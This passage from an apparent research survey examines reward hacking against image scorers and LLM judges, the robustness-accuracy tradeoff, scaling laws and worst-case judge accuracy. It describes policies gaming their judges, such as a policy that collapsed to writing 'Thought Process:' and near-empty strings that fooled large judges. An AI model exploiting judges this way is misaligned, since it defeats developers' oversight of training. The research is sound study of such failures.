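Both alterations improved all three scores, and combining them worked best. But these results don't quite fit the explanation that smoothing reduced reward hacking. If training on the raw score had led the generator into regions that HPSv2 overrates, smoothing should have lowered the HPSv2.1 score while raising the other two. Smoothing raised the HPSv2.1 score instead, and training on the raw score had already improved the other two. Smoothing may therefore have helped mainly by making the gradient easier to follow.

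The signs of hacking were fainter on another set of prompts, where DRaFT with the raw score raised HPSv2.1 from 24.02 to 25.59 but lowered PickScore from 21.02 to 20.96. The combined method raised PickScore to 21.12. Kim and Sim also found that sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67) during fine-tuning. Many things change together during a training run, so these correlations are weak evidence that sharpness caused the loss of quality.

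Kim and Sim's human study had only 17 raters, and they acknowledge that it was too small to be conclusive. The main evidence comes from other scorers, which may share HPSv2's weaknesses. If the improvement is real, developers can keep an accurate scorer and change how training uses it instead of replacing it with a more robust one.

### Reinforcement learning from image scores

Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the scorer. Flow-GRPO, for example, adapts GRPO to image generators, which then have to find high-scoring images by sampling. That should make invisible pixel patterns harder to discover, but it does not prevent reward hacking.

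*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that human-preference scorers and prompt-consistency scorers both contribute to reward hacking. Training on several scorers at once only partly helps, because different scorers often lead to the same failure, images with artifacts. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that aesthetic and preference rewards lead to oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while consistency rewards lead to deformed objects.

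Most of these failures are easy to see, so a scorer that resisted only small perturbations might still reward them. Strong colour and contrast probably do accompany attractive pictures in ordinary data, so they would be fakeable features of the kind the first view describes. The survey also reports that some sampling methods leave noise in the finished image, which a scorer may reward as if it were fine texture. Robustness to small changes would be more likely to help with this smaller-scale failure.

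In other cases, the scorer may be accurate but measure too narrow a property. *GARDO* (2025) describes training with a reward for legible text, measured by a character-recognition program. Flow-GRPO raised this reward but lowered image quality. The program could read every word correctly and still fail to detect the decline, because it doesn't measure the rest of the picture. Making it more robust would not change that. A KL penalty can limit the damage, but *GARDO* lists avoiding reward hacking and exploring new kinds of high-scoring image as competing goals.

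Developers have also tried changing the reward. *AR-GRPO* (2025) converts the CLIP and HPSv2 scores into three levels, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and adds these to the original scores. A tiny improvement usually leaves the level unchanged and raises only the original score, so the method weakens the incentive for small exploits without removing it.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward against the generator, so the scorer changes as the generator's images do. Its images won 70% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO's on quality when PickScore was the comparison reward, and 85.3% on aesthetics when the text-recognition reward was used. These results support the reply to Gleave and McLean that a judge needs to be right only about the current policy's outputs, if developers keep updating it. They are not evidence about norm-bounded robustness, because the scorer learns from the generator's images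 instead of small alterations to a fixed set.

### What robustness costs a CLIP encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made CLIP's image encoder robust without using any labels. They trained it to give an altered image nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gives the unaltered one:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

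Here $x_i$ is a training image, $z$ its altered copy and $\varepsilon$ the limit on the change to each pixel value. The training took about 0.2% as much computation as training the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues then put the new encoder into LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them, and left the rest unchanged.

Croce and colleagues also tested the same robust encoder on two datasets of similarity judgments, in which people had chosen which of two images looked more like a reference image. The encoder's choice is the image whose embedding is closer to the reference's. The NIGHTS dataset uses synthetic images that differ in features such as pose and shape, and BAPPS uses small patches of real images with various distortions. All figures in the table use a perturbation limit of 4/255 in both training and attack.

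| Task | Standard encoder: clean / attacked | Robust encoder: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions (COCO score) | 115.5 / 3.1 | 102.4 / 40.9 |
| LLaVA, general questions (VQAv2) | 74.5 / 0.0 | 68.3 / 30.5 |
| LLaVA, questions about written text (TextVQA) | 37.1 / 0.0 | 27.6 / 10.9 |
| Similarity judgments (NIGHTS) | 81.7% / 0.0% | 87.2% / 65.4% |
| Similarity judgments (BAPPS) | 65.6% / 0.1% | 73.2% / 14.2% |

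The robust encoder did worse than the standard one at describing unaltered images but better at judging their similarity, so the effect of robustness on accuracy depends on the task as well as the encoder. People judge similarity by what they can see, so an encoder that ignores invisible changes should agree with them more often. Reading text in a picture depends on fine detail, which may be why TextVQA had the largest proportional loss. Some of the loss may also come from LLaVA's other components, which were trained with the original embeddings.

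Part of the loss of accuracy is avoidable. TeCoA, an earlier method, trains the encoder to classify altered ImageNet pictures correctly. With training perturbations limited to 2/255, it lowered LLaVA's average on four tasks from 76.2 to 61.6, while the newer method lowered it only to 71.1 and was slightly more robust to attacks of 4/255. A small limit may be enough to get useful gradients. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which keeps high accuracy because it was trained against only small perturbations.

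The gains on NIGHTS and BAPPS call for some caution because neither encoder had been trained on similarity judgments. Once trained on them, Croce and colleagues' robust encoders were competitive with DreamSim, the leading ordinary similarity measure, but did not clearly surpass it. Earlier robust measures had lost considerable accuracy. The results are good evidence that robustness can come with almost no loss of accuracy on a task based on human perception, but weaker evidence that it improves on the best ordinary scorer. Aesthetic scorers also learn from people's reactions to images, so results on similarity judgments are probably a better guide to these scorers than LLaVA's results.

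### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained the same generator against the standard and robust versions of a scorer and had people rate the images. Kawar and colleagues had human ratings but did not train the generator. Ganz and Elad compared two versions of CLIP but relied on automatic ratings, and Kim and Sim smoothed a fixed scorer instead of training a robust one.

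Schlarmann and colleagues' method makes such an experiment more practical than Kim and Sim suggest, since it needs no new labels and little computation. Researchers could fit the same kind of preference scorer to the standard and robust encoders, using the same human data, then measure each scorer's accuracy on new image pairs. They could then fine-tune copies of one generator against each scorer, with DRaFT in some runs and Flow-GRPO in others. People who did not know which scorer had trained which generator would rate images that each generator produced at several distances from the starting model.

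If the robust scorer were less accurate but trained better generators with both methods, that would strongly support the tradeoff explanation. If it trained better generators and was just as accurate, the standard scorer's weakness would be a defect of its training. If it helped only with DRaFT, that would suggest bad gradients, which matter much less for language policies that learn only from scores. If generators trained on either scorer produced the same garish colours and written-out prompts, robustness to small perturbations would not have removed the features that cause them.

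## Whether scale and data shrink the tradeoff

No amount of data or computing power can remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. But real classifiers may lose accuracy for other reasons, such as too few training images or too small a network, and more data and larger networks should reduce that part of the loss. If most of the loss comes from such limits, developers of judges could expect accuracy and robustness to improve together as their models grow.

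### Why the loss might not be inherent

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argued that a dataset large enough for an accurate classifier may be too small for a robust one. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and each example has $d$ noisy features:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\;\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta\|=\sqrt{d}$$

A simple learner estimates the direction $\theta$ by averaging $yx$ over its training examples. Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, $\sigma$ is 5, and an attacker can shift each feature by 0.25. One training example gives more than 99.9% clean accuracy, because its slight agreement with $\theta$ adds up over 10,000 features. But each entry of the estimate is mostly noise, with a typical size of about 4, and an attacker who shifts every feature against the sign of its entry cuts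 accuracy to about 50%. Averaging 100 examples makes the noise ten times smaller, and the classifier is almost always right, with or without an attack.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning method needs the extra data. If the attacker's limit stays fixed as $d$ grows, robust learning takes about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses a single fixed alteration for each class, so it doesn't need an attacker who adapts to the classifier. This makes the result more relevant to judges than most results about perturbations, because a policy's habits also change many responses in the same way.

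Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shows the pattern this model predicts. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified almost all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so overfitting mainly affected its robustness.

The extra data may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that robustness mostly requires a classifier to give the same answer for an image and its close neighbours, whatever the answer is. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label 500,000 more, and then trained a robust network on both sets with TRADES. They also prove that, in Schmidt and colleagues' model, this method needs only as many true labels as ordinary learning does. The first classifier is right more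 often than wrong, so its labels still point towards $\theta$ on average, and the noise shrinks as the unlabelled examples accumulate.

On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 55.4% robust accuracy and 84.9% clean accuracy with the labelled images alone. Adding the extra images raised these to 62.5% and 89.7%. The extra images improved robustness only when the model was trained for it, since ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

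A larger dataset would not help a network that is too simple to represent a robust classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejects the idea that the tradeoff is inherent in recognizing images, because people seem to do it robustly. In his first example, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum matches the label more than 99.9% of the time. The sum is typically only about 800 away from zero, and an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move it by 20,000. Rounding every feature back to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack. A slightly more complex classifier can do this rounding and be both accurate and robust, but a linear classifier cannot, so it has to trade accuracy for robustness.

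Schmidt and colleagues found a practical version of this on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. Adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of images it needed to become robust.

Nakkiran's other example is closer to a judge's situation. One feature gives the answer directly, but so faintly that an attacker can erase it. The remaining features also determine the answer, but only through a very long calculation. Ordinary training can reach perfect accuracy by using the faint feature, whereas a robust classifier has to do the calculation. Similarly, a judge that can't check a proof has to rely on signs such as a confident tone. A more capable judge could check the proof, but if tone already predicts the label well, ordinary training does little to make it check.

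Another argument is that the tradeoff is not inevitable when classes are far enough apart. If images of different classes always differ by more than twice as much as an attacker can change an image, no altered image of one class can match an altered image of another. A classifier could therefore label every original and altered image correctly. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem lacks this gap between classes, because an altered example of one class can be identical to an ordinary example of the other. Such a gap in real data would show that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but learning it could still take far more images or computation than anyone has.

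### The record on CIFAR-10

Both kinds of accuracy have risen together since the first experiments. The table shows networks trained to resist changes of up to 8/255.

| Source | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2017), wide network | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES, as tested by Carmon and colleagues | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 89.7% | 62.5% |
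| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Later evaluators used stronger attacks, so the table slightly understates the progress. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses figures from RobustBench, a public ranking with a standard set of attacks. Robust accuracy in that ranking rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% in 2023.

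Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, got the last result in the table by training on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images. The best ordinary networks reach nearly 100% clean accuracy, so the robust network still loses about 6 points. Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost about 8. The loss has shrunk only a little, but robust accuracy has risen by 28 points.

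Computing power alone contributed little to this progress. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks and fitted a curve in which robust accuracy is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01. On that curve, ten times as much computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%. The most useful predictors of robustness in their experiments were synthetic data, the training loss and the size of the network.

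How developers divide the computation also matters. For about the same training cost as the previous leading method, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, and its robust accuracy was about one point higher. They modelled a network's loss on attacked test images as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero with scale, but $E$ does not. The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times as many as their best network used.

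Some of the remaining error may come from flawed test images. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The team judged 727 of these images invalid because the attack had left no clear picture of the original object. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people could classify all the other attacked test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

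The agreement between these two figures is suggestive, but the study was small and the limit is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The attacks also targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them. Some of the apparent tradeoff seems to come from invalid images, which the attack has changed so much that a horse, for example, now looks like something else. A classifier that correctly reports the new appearance is counted as wrong. With these images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so most of the gap between them remains.

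Ordinary large-scale training also helps against changes with no norm bound. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on altered pictures such as photographs covered by geometric patterns. The attacks' success rate fell by about 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training data and by about 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the fitted curve falls by only 13.5 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures do not separate the two effects.

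The quality of the data seemed to matter as much as its quantity. DINOv2, which was trained on carefully selected images, was at least as robust as models trained on about 155 times as many. However, Zimmerli and colleagues chose these attacks in advance, and attacks tailored to each model's weaknesses would probably have succeeded more often.

### Larger judges

Early experiments on reward models suggested that size helps. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to reproduce its preferences. They found that the gold reward followed simple curves as they optimized the policy:

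$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, α measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization reduces it. In best-of-n selection, the gold reward peaks when $d$ is $\alpha/2\beta$. Halving β while keeping α fixed would double the peak gold reward, and the peak would occur at four times the KL divergence.

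Larger judges had a lower β in both kinds of optimization. Gao and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, because they think β mainly reflects what happens when the policy's responses no longer resemble the judge's training data. This is the opposite of a tradeoff, but the gold reward was a model from the same family and may have shared the judges' errors.

The results for prompted judges are more complicated. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run in which a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters judged a 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. The judge could see the reference answer. The policy stopped solving problems, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all its responses as correct.

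Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". In the table, the average false-positive rate covers all ten responses on five sets of questions, and the worst rate is for a single response on one set. VerifyBench and its harder version measure accuracy on ordinary, human-labeled responses. The last three judges had special training for the task.

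| Judge | Accuracy: VerifyBench / Hard | False positives: average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.05% / 80.20% | 12.6% / 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.30% / 78.30% | 66.8% / 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.95% / 61.30% | 76.9% / 92.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.50% / 77.10% | 80.6% / 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.15% / 84.30% | 14.6% / 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.00% / 85.30% | 12.4% / 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.70% / 88.80% | 6.0% / 37.3% |
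| Multi-sub RM 7B | 95.00% / 82.50% | 1.1% / 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 94.45% / 84.40% | 0.1% / 2.9% |
| Master-RM 32B | 95.15% / 86.80% | 0.8% / 5.4% |

False positives did not rise steadily with size across the Qwen2.5 family, despite the apparent tradeoff between the two Qwen2.5 judges. The larger of the two is 5 points more accurate on VerifyBench but accepts five times as many empty answers. Across the family, false positives were lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the model was too weak to be a useful judge. They rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Wang found that policies fooled larger judges in this family less, but that finding came from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a range where the two studies broadly agree.

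The largest judges may fail because they are good at mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's response. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder set of mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. On mathematics, at least, the weakness seems to come from a mistake about the task that better instructions can mostly correct, rather than from the features that make the judge accurate.

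Asking a judge to reason first did not reliably help. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, the average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter judge. The reasoning model o1 did better than the other general-purpose judges. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, only the judges distilled from a stronger judge's reasoning avoided reward hacking, as measured by the stronger judge's scores. Training a judge to reason may therefore help more than prompting it to. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

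### More preference data

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data led to higher gold rewards and less reward hacking. Repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" hypothesizes that two judges with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally hard to exploit, whether they reached that loss through size or data. Its best-of-1000 results gave weak evidence for this. If the hypothesis held in general, developers could choose the judge with the lowest loss, but it probably doesn't, because equally accurate judges differed in how hard they were to exploit in later experiments.

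More data of the same kind corrects errors due to chance, such as the noise in Schmidt and colleagues' model. It does not stop a judge from relying on a feature that really does predict the label. In the polish example, a million more answers from the same policy would only strengthen the evidence that polish is the better predictor. Unlabelled answers would not help either if the judge labelled them itself, because it would give polished answers high scores and then train on those scores.

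New data from the current policy can correct such errors because the feature no longer predicts quality in that data. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that their curve for reinforcement learning starts again each time developers retrain the judge. If $k$ rounds of training together cover the distance $d$, the final gold reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than after a single round covering the same distance. For four rounds, the gain is about $1.4\,\beta d$. They did not test this prediction, and it assumes that each new judge is as good on its policy's responses as the first judge was on the original ones.

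### Adversarial data

A small number of well-chosen examples can do what a huge amount of ordinary data would not. If one ordinary response in 10,000 were nearly empty, developers would need 200 million responses to collect 20,000 nearly empty ones. Zhao and colleagues made 20,000 directly by having GPT-4o-mini solve problems and keeping only the first sentence of each solution, which usually did little more than restate the task. They labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples.

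Comparing Multi-sub RM with Master-RM 7B gives the clearest test of the added data. Both started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only Master-RM was trained on the truncated solutions. Its average false-positive rate was 0.1% instead of 1.1%, and its worst was 2.9% instead of 11.5%. Its accuracy was 0.55 points lower on VerifyBench and 1.9 points higher on the hard version. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary examples of the judging task, which had already cut the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%.

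Master-RM also resisted strings absent from its training data, such as a single colon. This matters because new strings are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of text for sentences similar to the known ones and found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K questions.

The hardened judges work well against responses with almost no content, but they were tested on no other kind of attack, and no policy was trained against them. A fluent solution with an arithmetic slip, like those in Wang's runs, might still fool them. As with scrambled text, the small loss of accuracy on VerifyBench doesn't show how much accuracy a judge would lose if it stopped relying on length or tone.

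An experiment on images gives reason to expect gaps in this kind of protection. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs covered by geometric patterns. The networks learned to resist patterns with new shapes but not with new colours.

### Policies grow too

A larger judge may not be safer if developers use it to train a larger policy. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost no difference in how far each could be optimized before the gold reward fell. The gap between the judge's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same for both. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training.

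That is only two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate its judge. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can. A stronger policy can also write more convincing wrong answers and find errors that a weaker one never samples. Huang and colleagues suggest their policy did not exploit some of its verifier's flaws because it never sampled the errors that would have done so. But a stronger policy also solves more problems without cheating, so cheating can add less to its reward.

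Making the judge much larger than the policy does not guarantee safety either. In the collapsed run, the judge had about ten times as many parameters as the policy. It could probably have solved many of the problems that the policy no longer attempted, but it still rewarded a heading with nothing under it.

### Measuring what robustness costs at each size

Researchers could settle much of this question by training one family of judges at five or six sizes, with several amounts of preference data at each size. They would train each judge twice, once with adversarial examples added and once with the same number of extra ordinary examples. The adversarial examples should include both fixed strings and outputs from policies trained to exploit earlier judges, and researchers should reserve some kinds of exploit for testing.

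The researchers would then score each judge on its accuracy on ordinary responses and on its exploitability. To measure exploitability, they would train a copy of the same policy against each judge and use an answer key to see how much of the rise in reward was false. They would repeat this with policies of at least three sizes, since a judge that is safe for a small policy may not be safe for a large one.

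Researchers could analyse the results by fitting the curve that Bartoldson and colleagues used for image classifiers to the judges' loss on ordinary preference pairs, with separate fits for judges trained with and without adversarial examples. If the constant $E$ were higher for the hardened judges, the difference would estimate the additional loss that no amount of scale removes. If the two constants were equal but the hardened judges needed more parameters or data to approach them, Nakkiran's or Schmidt and colleagues' explanation would fit better. If the two curves were the same at every size but only the hardened judges resisted exploitation by the policies, then exploitability in this family would reflect a gap in the training data rather than a tradeoff.

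## Worst-case accuracy over the responses a policy can reach

A developer choosing between existing judges can't train a family of new ones first, but could compare the existing judges' accuracy on the worst responses that the policy could learn to write. This might be a better measure than average accuracy, which is easy to measure but doesn't show what happens when training makes the judge's errors more common, or robust accuracy, which covers only small changes to existing responses. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction for metrics that compare a text with a reference. They call a metric statistically aligned if it correlates with human ratings, and they treat strategic alignment as a separate property because people and programs may game a metric once it becomes an objective.

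### From the worst response to the worst distribution

The simplest measure of worst-case accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the single response where it does worst. This doesn't help us choose a judge, because almost every judge accepts some bad response and would therefore score zero.

A less extreme version considers every distribution of responses within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on a share $p$ of the starting policy's responses, by accepting bad ones or rejecting good ones. The smallest KL divergence that raises this share to $q$ comes from multiplying the probability of every error by the same factor and reducing all other probabilities in proportion:

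$$\mathrm{KL}=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The worst case is the largest $q$ that the limit allows. If $p$ is 0.1% and the limit is 3 nats, $q$ is about 53%, because the two terms are then about 3.35 and −0.36, which add up to about 3.

| Errors among the starting policy's responses | Largest share within 1 nat | Largest share within 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 53% |
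| 1% | 36% | 77% |
| 5% | 56% | 100% |

These figures are far worse than some real methods could produce. Best-of-54 selection also has a KL divergence of about 3 nats. But if 0.1% of the starting policy's responses are errors, only about 5.3% of sets of 54 samples contain one, so best-of-54 can select an error at most that often.

### Why this worst case adds nothing to average accuracy

The formula depends on the judge's error rate, not on which responses it gets wrong. Two judges with the same error rate therefore have the same worst case, and a judge with a lower error rate never has a worse one. Favoring some errors over others would not make the worst case any worse, because it would increase the KL divergence without increasing the total share of errors.

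*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves a more general result for classifiers. It applies to f-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence, when each prediction is scored only as right or wrong. Under those conditions, a developer who chooses a model's settings to minimize worst-case error will also minimize ordinary error.

Worst-case accuracy can be less informative than average accuracy. If a judge errs on more than about 5% of the starting policy's responses, a limit of 3 nats still allows a policy whose responses are all ones the judge gets wrong. Judges that are 70%, 80% and 90% accurate on the starting policy's responses would therefore all have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

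Other limits account for where the errors are. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) limits the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability must move between inputs, and shows that this limit is closely linked to adversarial training. But a developer would need a suitable distance between responses, and the number of edited words is a poor guide to what a policy can easily learn.

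The sizes of the errors matter too. Suppose one judge overrates 1% of responses by 1 point and another overrates 0.1% of them by 10 points. Both overrate responses by 0.01 points on average. Within 3 nats, the average overrating can rise to 0.77 points for the first judge and 5.3 for the second. Worst-case accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because every error counts equally.

### Counting the errors that training can use

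Training does not reward a policy for good responses that the judge rejects. Suppose two judges each misjudge 1% of the starting policy's responses, but one errs only by rejecting good responses and the other only by accepting bad ones. They have the same average accuracy and worst-case accuracy under a KL limit, but only the second has false positives that the policy can exploit. Shang and colleagues showed that the harm from an error depends on whether the reward is too high or too low.

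The policy also has to be able to learn the error. If a judge's false positives are unrelated arithmetic slips, there may be no habit that produces them reliably. If they all open with the same sentence, the policy can learn to write that sentence on every prompt. A useful criterion therefore considers only the policies that training could produce, and counts only the bad responses that the judge accepts:

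$$\text{reachable worst-case accuracy}=1-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_r}\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,y\text{ is bad and } r \text{ accepts } y\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the judge and $\Pi_r$ is the set of policies that could result from training on its rewards, given a starting policy, a training method and a length of training. The probability is an average over prompts. If the judge gives graded scores, the developer can set a threshold for acceptance, such as the typical score of a good response to the same prompt.

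Worst-case accuracy over reachable responses can rank judges differently than average accuracy does, but nobody can calculate it exactly because that would require doing every possible training run. Developers have to estimate it, and each estimation method can miss some errors.

### The lowest-scoring category

The easiest way to estimate worst-case accuracy is to use an ordinary labelled test set. The developer divides the prompts into categories, such as mathematics and coding, and compares judges by their accuracy in their weakest categories instead of their overall accuracy.

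Frick and colleagues tested this idea with nine reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. Each training pair matched the highest-scoring response, marked as preferred, with a response from a randomly chosen rank. They used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs, then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses without knowing which model wrote them. The policies were up for six days, and people cast 12,190 votes.

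The nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216 depending on the judge used to train them, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four policies were rated slightly below the untrained model, although the differences were within the margin of error. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, had the lowest rating.

To test the weakest-category idea, Frick and colleagues standardized each category's scores across the reward models, then took different quantiles of each model's six category scores, where 0 is the weakest category and 1 is the strongest. For nearly every measure, lower quantiles correlated better with the policies' ratings. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 at a low quantile. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a judge's weakness in any domain during training.

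The evidence for this explanation is limited. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the policies' ratings. DPO also learned from responses that the starting model had already written, so no policy could find a new exploit and repeat it. A judge that is bad at coding could simply have taught its policy bad coding. The researchers acknowledge that PPO may lead to more reward hacking or need different qualities in a judge.

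Their other results include an apparent exception. On coding problems with known answers, the reward model InternLM2-7B preferred the correct solution only 44% of the time, worse than guessing. People still gave the policy trained with it the third-highest rating of the nine. These coding problems were not among the six categories of human votes, and few Arena users may have asked for code that would expose this weakness.

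Measuring accuracy by prompt category can also miss attacks. A judge can do well on mathematics, coding and every other subject but accept an opening brace as a correct answer in all of them. Small categories also bias the lowest measured accuracy downward. If a judge is 70% accurate in each of six categories, with 200 test pairs per category, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 66%.

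### Large samples from the starting policy

A developer can look for exploitable errors directly by sampling many responses to each prompt and checking the ones that the judge scores highest. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did this for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 responses per problem. They fitted one curve to the judge's score and another to the true reward as selection became stronger, and measured the gap between them:

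$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here, $f$ is the curve for the true reward, $g$ the curve for the judge's score, $x$ the square root of the KL divergence, and $k$ the end of the measured range. When the true reward was the correctness of the final answer, $\gamma$ predicted the results of both best-of-64 selection and PPO well. With PPO, it accounted for more than 70% of the variation between judges.

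Testing one judge this way took more than 500,000 model inferences, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small test set that would give similar results. The table shows the fraction of the variation in $\gamma$ that some of their designs explained. In the first two designs, the judge compares one correct solution with one wrong one.

| Test | Policy trained for mathematics | General-purpose policy |
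|---|---|---|
| Human solution against GPT-4 error, as in RewardBench | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten solution against an error from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One correct and nine wrong: correct one must beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One correct and nine wrong: average over pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Three correct and three wrong: every correct one must beat every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three correct and three wrong: average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

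The RewardBench design did badly partly because its correct and wrong solutions looked different. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the same solutions rewritten by GPT-4o averaged 407. A judge could therefore do well or badly on this test because it favored longer or shorter solutions. The designs that failed a judge for overrating a single wrong answer are small worst-case tests, and they predicted $\gamma$ better than the designs that averaged over pairs, which supports counting the worst errors.

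However, the tests that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but 74% of the variation in PPO results. The best design for PPO explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO needs a stable learning signal more than a perfect ranking. With only 14 reward models, the difference may also be due to chance.

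Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain which errors a sample of a given size can reveal. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses whose score is at quantile $u$, so that $Q(0.99)$ covers responses scored above 99% of the others. The average true reward under best-of-$N$ selection is then

$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ gives most weight to the highest scores. With 64 samples, about half of the weight falls in the top 1%. If the judge's errors lie only in the top share $\delta$ of scores, they can change the result by at most $N\delta$ times the range of the true reward. An error in the top 0.001% can therefore change the accuracy of best-of-1,024 selection by only about 1 percentage point, although training might make that error common. A large sample can also miss combinations of habits that the starting policy almost never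 produces.

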